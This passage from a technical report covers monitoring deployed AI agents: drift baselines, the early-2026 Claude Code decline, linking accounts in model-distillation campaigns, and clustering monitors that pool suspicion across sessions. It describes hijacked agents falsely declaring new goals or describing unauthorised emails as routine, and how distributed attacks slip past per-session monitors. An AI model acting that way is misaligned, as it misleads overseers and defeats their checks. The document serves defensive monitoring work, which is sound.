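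### Simulated drift and live agents

Most published figures on agent drift come from simulations. Rath simulated 847 workflows and modelled their behaviour on GPT-4 and Claude 3 models, which are now several generations old. Detectable drift began after a median of 73 interactions, and drifted workflows completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. These numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they don't measure how often real agents drift. Some are also partly circular. For example, drifted workflows needed three times as much human help, but the score that classifies a workflow as drifted includes how often people step in.

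Marín and Chaudhary nevertheless cite the figure of 73 interactions, along with eleven case studies of live agents, to support an estimate that an agent without adaptive controls crosses a safety limit within hundreds of operations. They leave testing their own system to later work.

Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 scenarios that a language model wrote, with another instance of a language model as the judge. MI9 detected 99.81% of the violations, compared with 93.98% for a combination of standard monitoring and policy tools. This is little evidence of how well MI9 detects slow drift, because the result covers all six of its parts together, including its rules on permissions and forbidden sequences of actions, and there is no separate figure for the drift detector.

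Dubey applied the cumulative sum to the steps of a single run, testing it on 2,823 recorded runs of live agents across three frameworks. The detector learns from healthy runs to predict each next step, then adds up its prediction errors. Compared with a detector that judged each step separately, it detected 9 percentage points more of the failures that had at most three steps to develop, and 40 points more of those that had nine or more. This supports adding up evidence when a change unfolds slowly, although these changes took a few steps rather than several weeks, and Dubey introduced most of the failures deliberately.

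Some companies already use baselines to monitor deployed agents. Microsoft's identity service, Entra, builds one from each agent's normal activity and flags an agent that requests resources it doesn't usually use. It also flags sudden increases in sign-ins and repeated failures to gain access. All these detections run offline, after the activity has happened. A delay of some hours hardly matters when a change takes weeks, though it would be a serious weakness against a sudden theft.

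### Claude Code in early 2026

The best-documented slow change in a deployed agent came from the agent's own developer. In March 2026, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude Code was getting worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes to the product:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen.
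- On March 26, it introduced a fault that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. The agent then continued without knowing why it had chosen its earlier steps.
- On April 16, it told the agent to keep its text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. This reduced the score on one later test by 3%.

Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by April 20. The investigation took weeks because each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic found the first complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problem at first. A single baseline for all users would have had the same problem, but separate baselines for each version and setting could have shown that behaviour shifted when a particular setting changed.

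A customer, Stella Laurenzo, who works on AI infrastructure at the chip company AMD, found the change by analysing 6,852 sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ (2026), Laurenzo found that the agent had moved from researching before it acted towards editing straight away. In the same analysis, the number of files the agent read before each edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0, according to the technology blog Rentier Digital. An operator could compute this measure from a gateway log without access to the model.

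The audit shows that ordinary call records can reveal a slow change that the developer's tests missed, but it doesn't prove that the three changes caused the whole fall. It covers one customer's sessions from January to early April, starting before the first change, and the customer's own work may have changed in those months. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit.

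### Harmless causes

A drift alarm can have several innocent causes. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists many things that can change after a system is deployed, including users, prompts, the model, the documents it searches, its tools and its safety policies.

An agent's model can change without any action by the operator. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance between helpful and harmful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A provider can update the model behind a name, so an operator who records only the name may have no sign of the change. Where the provider offers fixed versions, the operator can choose one and record its exact identifier with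 every call.

Fixing a version gives less protection for tools. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same test inputs to 59 publicly available tools over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their answers although their version numbers stayed the same. Such a change could set off the repeated lookups described earlier, which look like data collection.

A changed tool may also be hostile. In a "rug pull", a tool behaves well until people trust it and then begins to misbehave. *MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks tools before and during use, and also periodically reviews each tool's record against examples of harmless behaviour. In its experiments, agents without this protection never resisted the rug pulls, while protected agents resisted between 79% and 98% of them on average, depending on the model. The experiments don't separate the effect of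 the periodic review from that of the other checks.

The tasks users give an agent can also change. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions over seven months and estimated, from prices for freelance jobs, that the value of the typical task rose by about 25%. Users were giving the agent bigger tasks, so a detector using a baseline from the first month would probably have flagged many of them by the seventh.

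The operator can separate some of these causes by replaying old work. Suppose the invoice company keeps 200 old invoices and has each agent process them again every week in a copy of its systems, where no payment is real. The results narrow down the cause:

| Live behaviour | Behaviour on the old invoices | Likely cause | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed in one agent | Unchanged | New work, or hostile text in new invoices | Recent invoices and the customer's instructions |
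| Changed in one agent | Changed | That agent's settings, instructions or memory | Configuration history and stored notes |
| Changed in all agents | Changed | A new model or tool | Model identifier and the tools' answers to test inputs |
| Changed in all agents | Unchanged | A seasonal or business-wide change in work | The same period in earlier months |

The replay has to allow for ordinary inconsistency. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that the same version's answers differed between runs 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in the other (*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also describes this comparison). A few different results among 200 invoices therefore mean little.

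Passing the test also doesn't clear an agent of suspicion, because an agent hijacked by text in new invoices will still process the old ones correctly. For the case in the first row of the table, a person has to look at what the agent has been reading.

### Renewing a baseline after review

If the company approves new work for an agent but keeps the old baseline, the weekly comparison will raise an alarm every time, and staff will learn to ignore it. But updating the baseline automatically would hide slow change, so the company has to decide that the new behaviour is acceptable before each update.

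Wang and colleagues adopt a new baseline only when an agent declares a new goal and its behaviour consistently fits that goal. They keep watching for manipulation of the goals meanwhile, since a hijacked agent could announce a new goal to excuse what it was doing. For the invoice company, a safer signal would be a change that a person made outside the agent, such as a new contract or a software release. Renewal could then take five steps:

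1. **Name the cause.** The reviewer identifies the change in the model, tools or work that explains the new behaviour. If there is no explanation, the old baseline stays.
2. **Read some runs.** The reviewer picks runs in which the changed feature was unusually high and checks them against the agent's permissions.
3. **Record new behaviour.** The new baseline uses only runs from after the approved change, and enough of them to cover a month-end.
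4. **Measure the total distance.** The company keeps the very first baseline and calculates how far the new one has moved from it.
5. **Set an expiry date.** One named person becomes responsible for reviewing the baseline before that date.

The fourth step guards against a reviewer who approves a small, reasonable change every month, which could let the baseline drift just as a self-updating one does. When the new baseline takes effect, the cumulative-sum test restarts from zero with the new mean.

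The fifth step comes from military testing, which has a similar problem. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that many assume a system stays the same between tests. An agent that stores memories may differ from one week to the next even though nobody has changed it. Where tests can't settle whether the agent is still acceptable, the researchers recommend that each approval have an assigned owner and conditions under which it expires.

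Narayanan and Nagaraj's system also checks regularly with the model provider which version is in use, and it changes the agent's approval status when the version changes. For an agent with few runs, this check may matter more than a date-based trigger, because after a version change the existing test results no longer apply to the model the agent uses.

### What an agent's stated reasoning adds

It seems natural to watch a model's written reasoning for drift too. Narayanan and Nagaraj argue that an agent's reasons can change while its results stay the same, which a monitor of results would miss. An invoice agent might approve the same payments, but now because a supplier's message calls them urgent instead of because the orders match. Their system converts the reasoning into numerical representations of its meaning and measures how far they move from the baseline. They have tested it only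 in their simulation of 17 agents.

The operator may see only a summary of an agent's reasoning, or none of it. Wang and colleagues list this as a limit of MI9, which relies on access to events such as a change of plan or goal. Agents that run through opaque services may expose only their actions.

Even where the text is available, the way a product displays or stores it can change. Laurenzo's audit found that the median length of the agent's reasoning fell from 2,200 characters in January to 600 in March. In a reply on the forum Hacker News, bcherny, of the Claude Code team, said that an interface change had removed reasoning from the stored transcripts without changing the reasoning itself, and had probably affected the analysis. Anthropic later confirmed that it had reduced the default amount of reasoning, so part of the fall may be real, but the transcripts alone couldn't show how much.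 The count of files read before each edit came from tool calls, which the interface change didn't affect.

Checking an agent's stated reasoning also gives weak protection against an attacker, because hostile text can influence that reasoning, just as it can influence whether the agent declares its task impossible. The agent may describe an unauthorised email as a routine step, but the gateway's log will still show an email to an unfamiliar address.

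The invoice company could therefore base its alarms on calls, data and cost, and read the agent's reasoning when it investigates an alarm. If the agent has begun to send more emails and its reasoning includes a note such as "the customer now wants confirmation of every payment", the reviewer can check this with the customer.

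## Finding accounts that act together

A baseline describes one agent or one account, so a job spread thinly over thousands of accounts may not change any single baseline. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts that carried almost 300,000 requests in ten days for the Chinese AI company Moonshot, or fewer than six requests per account per day. To detect this coordination, the operator has to look at many accounts at once and work out which serve the same aim.

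### The lesson from password guessing

Operators of login servers had this problem long before AI agents existed. Haugsness (2008), in *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing*, published logs from a system that received 216 login attempts in 32 hours, never more than 20 in an hour. The usernames were tried in alphabetical order. The attempts came from 138 network addresses, so no address made enough of them to trigger common blocking software.

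Javed and Paxson (2013), in *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, looked for such attacks in eight years of login records from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. An address that fails to log in once or twice could belong to an attacker or to someone who mistyped a password, so they counted failures across the whole laboratory, which normally had about 7 for every 100 logins. They then applied the cumulative-sum test to that count. With their settings, the test takes the number of failures in each group of 100 logins, subtracts 12, and adds the result to a running total. If an attack raises the average to 17 failures, the total grows by about 5 per group and reaches the alarm limit of 20 after roughly five groups, which takes about a day at that site.

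An alarm doesn't identify who is responsible, so Javed and Paxson first removed the address with the most failures and ran the test again. In about three-quarters of cases the alarm disappeared, so that address had caused it. For the rest, they set aside pairs of address and username that had logged in successfully before. They then graphed the connections between each remaining address and the servers and usernames it had tried, and looked for clusters with many connections inside them and few to the rest of the graph. They found dozens of distributed attacks, the longest lasting about six weeks. A detector that judged each address separately would have missed all of them. On records with known attackers removed, their detector raised 12 false alarms in eight years.

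Counting failures per 100 logins, instead of per hour, kept a busy day from looking like an attack. The invoice company could use a ratio too. It couldn't tell from its total of 3,000 requests a minute whether agents were copying the supplier database or doing month-end work. But suppose its agents normally read 110 supplier records for every 100 invoices they post. At month-end both numbers rise together, while copying raises only the number of records read.

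This works best when the attack is large compared with normal traffic. The laboratory had about 500 logins a day, so 50 guesses made a visible difference. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports that Anthropic attributes the campaign of 28.8 million exchanges mentioned earlier to operators affiliated with Alibaba. That campaign averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day, which would be 0.06% of the total for a provider with a billion requests a day. Such a provider would have to compute its totals over smaller groups, such as accounts less than a month old or accounts that connect through one hosting company.

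### Evidence that links accounts

Once the operator suspects a group, it needs evidence that the accounts belong together. Comparing the content of their sessions can help, but much of the evidence comes from elsewhere:

| Evidence | What the operator compares | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Cards, billing names and addresses | One company pays for several teams |
| Infrastructure | Network addresses, hosting companies, client software | An office, a mobile network or a popular program |
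| Account creation | Registration times, email patterns, claims for free credit | Forty students register during the same class |
| Timing | Bursts of requests, or accounts that take turns | Jobs that run on the same schedule |
| Displaced traffic | Use that appears on other accounts after a block | Software that switches to a company's spare account |

The first three kinds are the easiest to check but also the easiest to hide. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) notes that a determined attacker can scrub network, payment and device details. According to Anthropic's September report, Alibaba used nearly 5,000 accounts with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through home internet addresses.

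Displaced traffic is harder to hide, because someone who still needs the answers has to send the requests from other accounts. When Anthropic banned those accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Suppose a provider blocks 40 accounts that together send 12,000 requests a day. Within two hours, 60 accounts that used to send about five requests a day each begin sending at a rate of 200 a day each. The 60 accounts have replaced the missing volume, even if none of their registration details match. Before linking them to the 40, the provider should check whether similar accounts elsewhere grew at the same time, for example because a new model had just come out.

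### Combining weak links in a graph

The operator can treat each account as a point in a graph and connect two accounts when the evidence is strong enough. A simple way to combine several clues is to score each one by how much more often it occurs between accounts with the same operator than between unrelated accounts:

score = Σ log₁₀ (chance if same operator / chance if unrelated)

The figures below are illustrative:

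| Two accounts share | Chance if same operator | Chance if unrelated | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A payment card | 10% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 |
| A network address in the same week | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 3 |
| The hour of registration | 20% | 1 in 500 | 2 |
| Bursts in the same minutes | 20% | 1 in 500 | 2 |
| The same client software | 100% | 1 in 10 | 1 |

A service with 100,000 accounts has about 5 billion pairs of accounts. If 50,000 of those pairs share an operator, a shared card would occur in 5,000 of them and in 5,000 unrelated pairs, so five points gives only even odds that two accounts share an operator. Eight points gives odds of 1,000 to 1, and a pair with all four of the weaker clues can reach eight without sharing a card.

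That calculation assumes that unrelated accounts share each detail independently, which is often false. Suppose a company signs up its accounting department on a Monday morning. The staff share an address, a registration hour and software, and they all start work at nine. Every pair scores eight points, although all four clues have the same cause. The operator should count clues that usually occur together as one clue, and give less weight to a detail that many accounts share, so that an address shared by three accounts counts for much more than one shared by 3,000.

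A mistake can also spread through the graph. Suppose a 300-person office shares one network address, and one employee buys model access from a reseller that uses the same payment card for 2,000 customers. An operator that groups all connected accounts will merge about 2,300 accounts because of that one person. Requiring most accounts in a group to have links with several others prevents this, since the office and the reseller have only one account in common. Javed and Paxson's search for clusters with few outside connections uses the same idea.

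Resellers cause a harder problem because the accounts do share an operator. Anthropic's February disclosure describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests from AI laboratories with those of unrelated customers. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A graph of payments and addresses could identify such a network correctly without showing which customer sent which request. Some proxy services also use API keys stolen from legitimate companies, so an account correctly linked to a network can belong to a victim of theft.

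Client software has similar uses and limits. Ghiütte, Griffioen and Doerr argue in *Fingerprinting Tooling used for SSH Compromisation Attempts* that attackers who spread password guessing over many sources will probably reuse the same software on all of them, so identifying the software can connect the sources. This works well when the program is rare or custom, but adds almost nothing when thousands of honest customers use the same one.

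### A timing test

Suppose a provider has a list of 50 accounts with similar registration details. Each account sends about two requests an hour, so the group should send 100 an hour, or 1.67 a minute. In one minute, the provider receives 20. If the accounts act independently and are equally likely to send a request at any time, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of 20 or more is

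*P*(*N* ≥ 20) = Σ *e*^(−*λ*) *λⁿ* / *n*!, summed over *n* = 20, 21, 22 and so on, with *λ* = 1.67

This is about 2 in 10¹⁵. Over the 525,600 minutes in a year, the chance of one such minute is about one in a billion.

The provider must choose the 50 accounts before it looks at which accounts sent requests in that minute. A busy service receives thousands of requests every minute, so anyone could pick 20 accounts that happened to send one at the same time and calculate an equally tiny probability for them.

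Even with a list chosen in advance, the result doesn't prove that the accounts have a common operator. If 20 of them belong to unrelated companies whose agents check for new invoices on the hour, at least 20 requests will arrive together every hour. These accounts aren't independent because they follow the same clock, so a probability that assumes independence doesn't apply to them.

Javed and Paxson found both problems in real logins. Some automated jobs ran every six minutes for a year or every half hour for two months. They looked for such jobs by testing whether each client's logins were spread evenly across the minutes of the hour, as human logins should be. Even after they removed long-running automation, the number of failed logins varied more than it would if attempts were independent, because people differ and one person's failures affect their next attempt, so they switched to a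 distribution with more variation.

A better comparison keeps each account's habits and breaks only the links between accounts. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, does this by sliding each account's record along the timeline by its own random amount, about forty times. For scheduled jobs, the provider should slide each record by a whole number of days, or whole weeks if weekends are different. In 30 days of records, a request sent at 14:00 on the 3rd might move to 14:00 on the 19th. It can then compare the busiest minute in the real records with the busiest minute in each shifted version:

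- If the 20 requests came from hourly jobs, they still arrive together on the hour after the shift. The real minute is nothing unusual.
- If the 20 accounts were busy together at 14:07 on one day only, the shift scatters them. The busiest minute in the shifted records will typically have nine or ten requests, so the real one stands out.

If none of 999 shifted versions reaches 20, the probability of reaching 20 by chance is at most 1 in 1,000. That is much higher than 2 in 10¹⁵, but the test doesn't assume that requests are independent and evenly spread. A provider that tests 1,000 groups this way should still expect about one false alarm. The test will also miss a campaign that starts at the same time every day, so the provider would need other evidence to catch it.

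Unrelated accounts can act at the same time because of a shared event. If the service fails for ten minutes, thousands of programs will retry when it returns. To check for this, the provider can compare the suspected group with random groups of similar accounts in the same minute, since a recovery would cause a burst in all of them.

### Accounts that take turns

Some coordinated accounts are never busy together. Khilar studied software that spreads one queue of work over many API keys, where each worker waits for an answer before it sends the next request. Eight workers sharing 40 keys never have more than eight requests in progress. Each key starts and stops, but the total barely changes, because a worker that leaves one key soon starts on another. Khilar measures this as

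*R* = variance of the group's total activity / sum of the variances of each key's activity

*R* is about 1 for independent keys, higher for keys that are busy together, and lower for keys used in turn. When workers choose at random from a shared pool of keys, *R* falls as the workers get busier. If eight workers share 40 keys and each is busy 80% of the time, an average key is busy only 16% of the time. Khilar puts *R* at about 0.2 in this case, so a test for bursts would miss the group.

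Nearly equal request counts can also be a clue. If 50 independent accounts average 100 requests each, their counts should vary by ten or more either way. If every account has between 99 and 101, a program is probably assigning requests to them in turn. Khilar found two groups of 46 and 56 accounts with nearly identical counts in the records of a real model service.

Timing works best for finding the rest of a group when the provider has already confirmed a few of its accounts, perhaps through an alarm based on content. Khilar started from 20% of each group and ranked all the other accounts by how well their timing fitted. After 20 minutes, a randomly chosen member ranked above a randomly chosen outsider 92% to 100% of the time for some methods of sharing out the work, and 64% to 81% of the time for others. For a group of tool-using agents, the figure was 50%, the same as guessing. Even a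 high figure can leave many errors because outsiders greatly outnumber members. In a test with 703 accounts, members of one group ranked above outsiders 97% of the time, yet 28% of the accounts at the top of the ranking were outsiders. Searching without any confirmed accounts was harder still, and failed to find rotating groups that Khilar had planted in the real service's records.

The provider can also run an experiment in which it slightly delays the last part of a secret, random selection of about half its answers to suspected accounts. A worker that waits for each full answer will then start its next request late, even if it uses another account. If requests on a second account start later after delayed answers to the first than after normal ones, the two accounts probably share a worker. Schedules and outages can't produce this pattern because they don't depend on the provider's random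 choices. But a client can weaken the effect, so its absence doesn't clear an account.

None of these tests shows why accounts are connected. Khilar notes that timing shows only that they share machinery. The study included a legitimate company that spread its own work over ten keys, and the method identified those keys almost perfectly.

### The campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February 2026

The best-known example of account linking in AI is the February disclosure by Anthropic, which attributed the 24,000 fraudulent accounts mentioned earlier to three Chinese laboratories. Training one model on the answers of another, as they were doing, is called distillation. Each campaign looked different:

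| Laboratory | Exchanges | Pattern of use | Evidence Anthropic gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, with identical patterns across accounts | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, request metadata traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds of accounts of different types, using several routes to the model | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
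| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Nearly half the traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

Anthropic says it also compared network addresses and that, in some cases, other companies had seen the same actors. It mentions shared payments and coordinated timing only for DeepSeek, which sent less than 1% of the exchanges. For the two large campaigns, it relies mainly on metadata. It says the variety of accounts Moonshot used made the coordination harder to detect, which suggests that a search only for similar accounts would have missed some of it.

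MiniMax's switch to a new model is useful evidence of coordination, but many honest customers also switch on the first day. It would be much stronger evidence if other large customers moved gradually or if MiniMax's accounts all changed within the same hour. Anthropic doesn't say whether either happened.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic didn't publish the request logs or the list of accounts, and it didn't explain how it decided which accounts belonged to each group or how often its methods link unrelated customers. Outsiders can look up MiniMax's product plans but can't see the traffic that Anthropic compared with them. Payment and timing evidence can show only that accounts belong together. Identifying the laboratory behind them depends on the metadata, and showing that the answers trained a particular model would take evidence from the laboratory itself. When US officials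 accused Moonshot in July of copying a US model to build its Kimi K3, researchers objected that there was no public evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

Published reports lack detail about the signals because a precise description would help the next campaign avoid them. An independent auditor with access to the logs could check the claims without publishing the methods.

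### The US government's advisory and the replies

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, including the three that Anthropic had named. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) particularly recommends monitoring an account's use relative to its subscription price, new accounts that reach maximum use at once, and individual accounts with the throughput of a large company. The agencies also describe traffic that switches automatically to another route after a block.

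SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists further signs from the advisory, including accounts with similar registration and payment details, frequent switching between models, and pools of employee accounts that share work evenly. The advisory also warns that some operators automatically strip identifying metadata from their requests, and advises companies to compare timing and behaviour across pools of accounts.

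The signs of heavy use would catch some campaigns and miss others. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of up to about 860 per account. Moonshot's 5,380 accounts each sent fewer than six requests a day and would have shown none of these signs. Heavy use can also be legitimate. A company that has tested its agents with one provider may move them all to another in a single day, and its new account will reach its limit within minutes.

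The advisory gives some support to Anthropic's claims but doesn't fully corroborate them, because it relies partly on disclosures by the AI companies. SecureWorld also points out that the advisory presents no direct evidence for its statement that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations "groundless" the next day, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*, which also reports that Moonshot declined to comment. In a longer statement, carried in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, the ministry argues mainly that distillation is normal practice, that US companies have distilled Chinese models too, and that US companies' geographic restrictions are unfair. The ministry is disputing whether the conduct was wrong more than whether particular accounts belonged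 together. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai didn't immediately respond to AP, according to its *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. Earlier, Liu (2026), in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*, had asked the three laboratories in Anthropic's disclosure for comment and published no reply, and Alibaba didn't immediately answer Reuters in June.

### Sharing evidence between providers

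Each provider sees only the requests that reach its own service. The legal publication Lawfare reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said in February that they had been targets of distillation, and that the campaign Google described involved 100,000 queries. The advisory says Chinese companies spread their work over several providers, cloud platforms and resellers so that no one company can see all of it.

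Anthropic reports that the Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, collected answers to cybersecurity problems from another US laboratory's model and used Claude mainly to grade them. Anthropic would see a lot of grading in its logs and the other laboratory would see a lot of problem solving, so the campaign would be visible only in the two sets of logs together. SenseTime left even less to find when it bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, because it needed no accounts of its own to get them.

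Sharing evidence between sites can help when campaigns reuse the same addresses. Javed and Paxson compared the Berkeley laboratory's records with those of four other sites and found that half of the large attacks were part of wider campaigns. On average, about 70% of the attacking addresses in these appeared at more than one site in the same period. The figures come from password-guessing attacks before 2013, and addresses rented from home internet connections may overlap less.

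Providers mostly share indicators, which are details that another company can search for in its own records, such as network addresses, internet domains, payment cards and signatures of client software. Anthropic says it shares indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. To be useful, each indicator needs to come with the date the provider saw it, the number of accounts it connected, the provider's confidence in it, and an expiry date. Expiry dates matter because a home internet address that a proxy service used on Monday may carry only a family's traffic by Friday.

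Payment details need more protection. Two providers can look for cards used with both of them without exchanging the card numbers if they hash them with the same secret key. Either provider could use the key to test card numbers against the other's list, so each could send its hashes to a third party that doesn't hold the key and reports only the matches.

Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly groups an office with a fraudulent reseller and shares the office's address, the staff could lose access to several services at once. A provider should therefore look for its own evidence before acting on an outside indicator. It should also record where each indicator came from. Otherwise, a company could receive its own suspicion back from another company and mistake it for confirmation.

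The advisory calls for this kind of exchange, but SecureWorld notes that it doesn't specify who would organise it or what legal protection participants would have. The participants would be competitors sharing information about customers, some of whom will turn out to be honest.

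## Judging many sessions together

Payments, shared addresses and timing can link accounts without anyone reading their sessions. The sessions contain further evidence, but a monitor that reads them one at a time may find nothing wrong. Suppose someone wants to divert payments from the invoice company's customers. They ask an agent in one session which suppliers have the largest unpaid invoices. In another they ask who approves changes to bank details, and in a third they ask for a polite letter announcing a new account number. Employees make each of these requests for honest reasons, so only the three together look like preparation for fraud.

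The same thing can happen within one run, when a parent agent gives each sub-agent a piece of the task. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that a monitor that reads each sub-agent's record alone is no better able to detect this than one that reads single messages. These records are easy to group and review together, because the gateway's run and parent identifiers link them, but sessions on separate accounts have no such identifiers.

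### Adding up weak suspicion

Weak suspicion adds up across related sessions in the same way as weak clues that link accounts. Suppose one group of related sessions in 1,000 belongs to a harmful project, and a certain kind of request is three times as likely in a harmful project as in ordinary work. One such request raises the odds that a group is harmful from about 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. Seven such requests, one in each of seven related sessions, multiply the odds by 3⁷ = 2,187, so the group is about twice as likely to be harmful as not.

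Adding up the evidence from many sessions overstates it if the sessions share an innocent cause. For example, seven students on the same computer security course could produce the same seven requests.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how little single requests reveal about misuse. They took dangerous biology and computer security questions that leading models refuse, and had a model break them into smaller ones. Llama Guard, which classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, ranked a part of a refused question as more suspicious than a part of a permitted one 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training it on such parts raised this to 76%. The researchers then gave a model a list of up to 30 of each simulated user's most suspicious prompts to read together. A large model ranked correctly 86% of the time with the list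 and 71% without it, while a smaller one improved only from 76% to 79%.

An alternative is to record what a user has obtained, whatever reason they gave. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) starts from an expert-written list of the components each kind of attack needs. A model checks the output of every session against the list, and a program adds any new components to the user's total. The program flags the user once the total reaches a set share of what an attack requires. Harmless sessions and sessions that only repeat earlier components add nothing, so they can't dilute the evidence.

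On 336 test cases, a detector that judged each session separately had a recall of 44.6%. Adding up components across sessions raised recall to 75.0%, and about 95% of the flags were still correct. The cases covered only two kinds of harm, and the method can't recognise attacks that aren't on its list.

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested the seemingly simpler approach of giving one model the complete log of every session. It used one set of attacks spread over many sessions and a harder set that included attacks invisible in any single session. The model detected only about half as many attacks on the harder set, although the logs fitted easily within its input limit. Recall held up on both sets only when a program first picked out the 50 most suspicious fragments. The test was small, with 54 scenarios in each set and models from one company, but it suggests that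 choosing what the model reads matters as much as giving it more.

### Pooling across accounts, step by step

Keeping a list for each user works only if the operator knows which sessions belong to one user. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, instead group sessions by what they are about, whichever account they come from. Their monitor handles each new request in five steps:

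1. It scores the request. A language model reads the request with the conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. If the score is very high, the service refuses the request at once.
2. It turns the text into a vector. An embedding model converts the conversation into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. It matches the vector to a cluster, a group of related conversations. Each cluster has a centroid, a vector that summarises its members. The monitor multiplies the new vector by each centroid, number by number, and adds up the products. The cluster with the highest total is the closest. If even that total is below a threshold, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the closest one and shifts the centroid slightly.
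4. It stores the evidence. Each cluster keeps its suspicious conversations and their scores, without duplicates and with the most suspicious first.
5. It decides whether to call a second model. It does so if the new request scored high but not high enough for refusal, or if the cluster has gathered enough evidence. For the cluster to qualify, its highest few scores must add up to more than a threshold, and enough earlier conversations must have scored above a minimum.

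In an example with two-number vectors, a request has a score of 0.50 and the vector (0.8, 0.6). Cluster A has the centroid (1, 0) and cluster B has (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of the request's vector and the centroid is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80 for A and 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 for B. With a matching threshold of 0.90, the request joins B.

Cluster B already holds conversations from three other accounts, with scores of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35. The three highest scores now add up to 0.50 + 0.45 + 0.40 = 1.35. If the threshold for the sum is 1.2 and the minimum for each earlier conversation is 0.30, the monitor calls the second model. A monitor that refused only requests scoring above 0.80 would have let all four through.

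The second model receives a summary of the cluster and its most suspicious excerpts, each with its score and a session identifier. It is instructed to give more weight to related steps in different sessions than to repetition within one. It is also instructed to allow requests when the evidence is isolated, defensive or educational, and not to refuse merely because someone mentions vulnerabilities or patches. It must treat the excerpts as data and never follow instructions inside them. The user waits while the model decides whether to allow or refuse the request.

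Pooling adds to the privacy risks of the call log because the second model reads excerpts from several customers at once. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* also warns that pooling everyone's queries can leak information indirectly. For example, a customer might learn something about other customers' sessions from an unexpected refusal.

### Why clusters are cheaper than pairs

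A service could look for conversations related to a new request by grouping earlier conversations into clusters and comparing the request with each cluster's centroid. If one million conversations form 2,000 clusters, this takes 2,000 comparisons, while comparing the request with every earlier conversation takes a million. Comparing every pair of conversations takes about 500 billion, and the service would have to repeat the work as new requests arrived.

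In general, with *N* conversations, *M* clusters and vectors of *d* numbers, regrouping everything takes work proportional to *dN*². For the clustering monitor, the cost of one request is

ordinary check + *O*(*dM* + *M* log *M*) + *q* × cost of the second model

Here *O* means "grows in proportion to". The term *dM* is the work of comparing with the centroids, and *M* log *M* is the work of sorting the results. The value of *q* is 1 if the monitor calls the second model and 0 otherwise. The second model is by far the slowest part, but the monitor almost never calls it.

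The saving depends on having far fewer clusters than conversations. A service whose customers do more varied work would need more clusters, which would increase both comparison time and storage. Brown and colleagues found that storage grew linearly with the number of clusters in their tests.

### What the tests found

Brown and colleagues produced harmful traffic with a program that divides security exercises among agents in separate sessions. Some of the exercises come from Cybench, a collection of hacking challenges. At a moderate false positive rate, an ordinary monitor caught only about 20% of these divided attacks but almost every attack carried out in a single session.

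The researchers inserted the attacks at random points into recorded coding and web-chat conversations, with either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. They used 50 attack tasks and ran the test five times, with a new sample of harmless conversations each time. The ordinary monitor and the clustering monitor both used GPT-4.1 mini with the same safety instructions. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and a harmless conversation counted as a false positive if the monitor refused at least one request in it.

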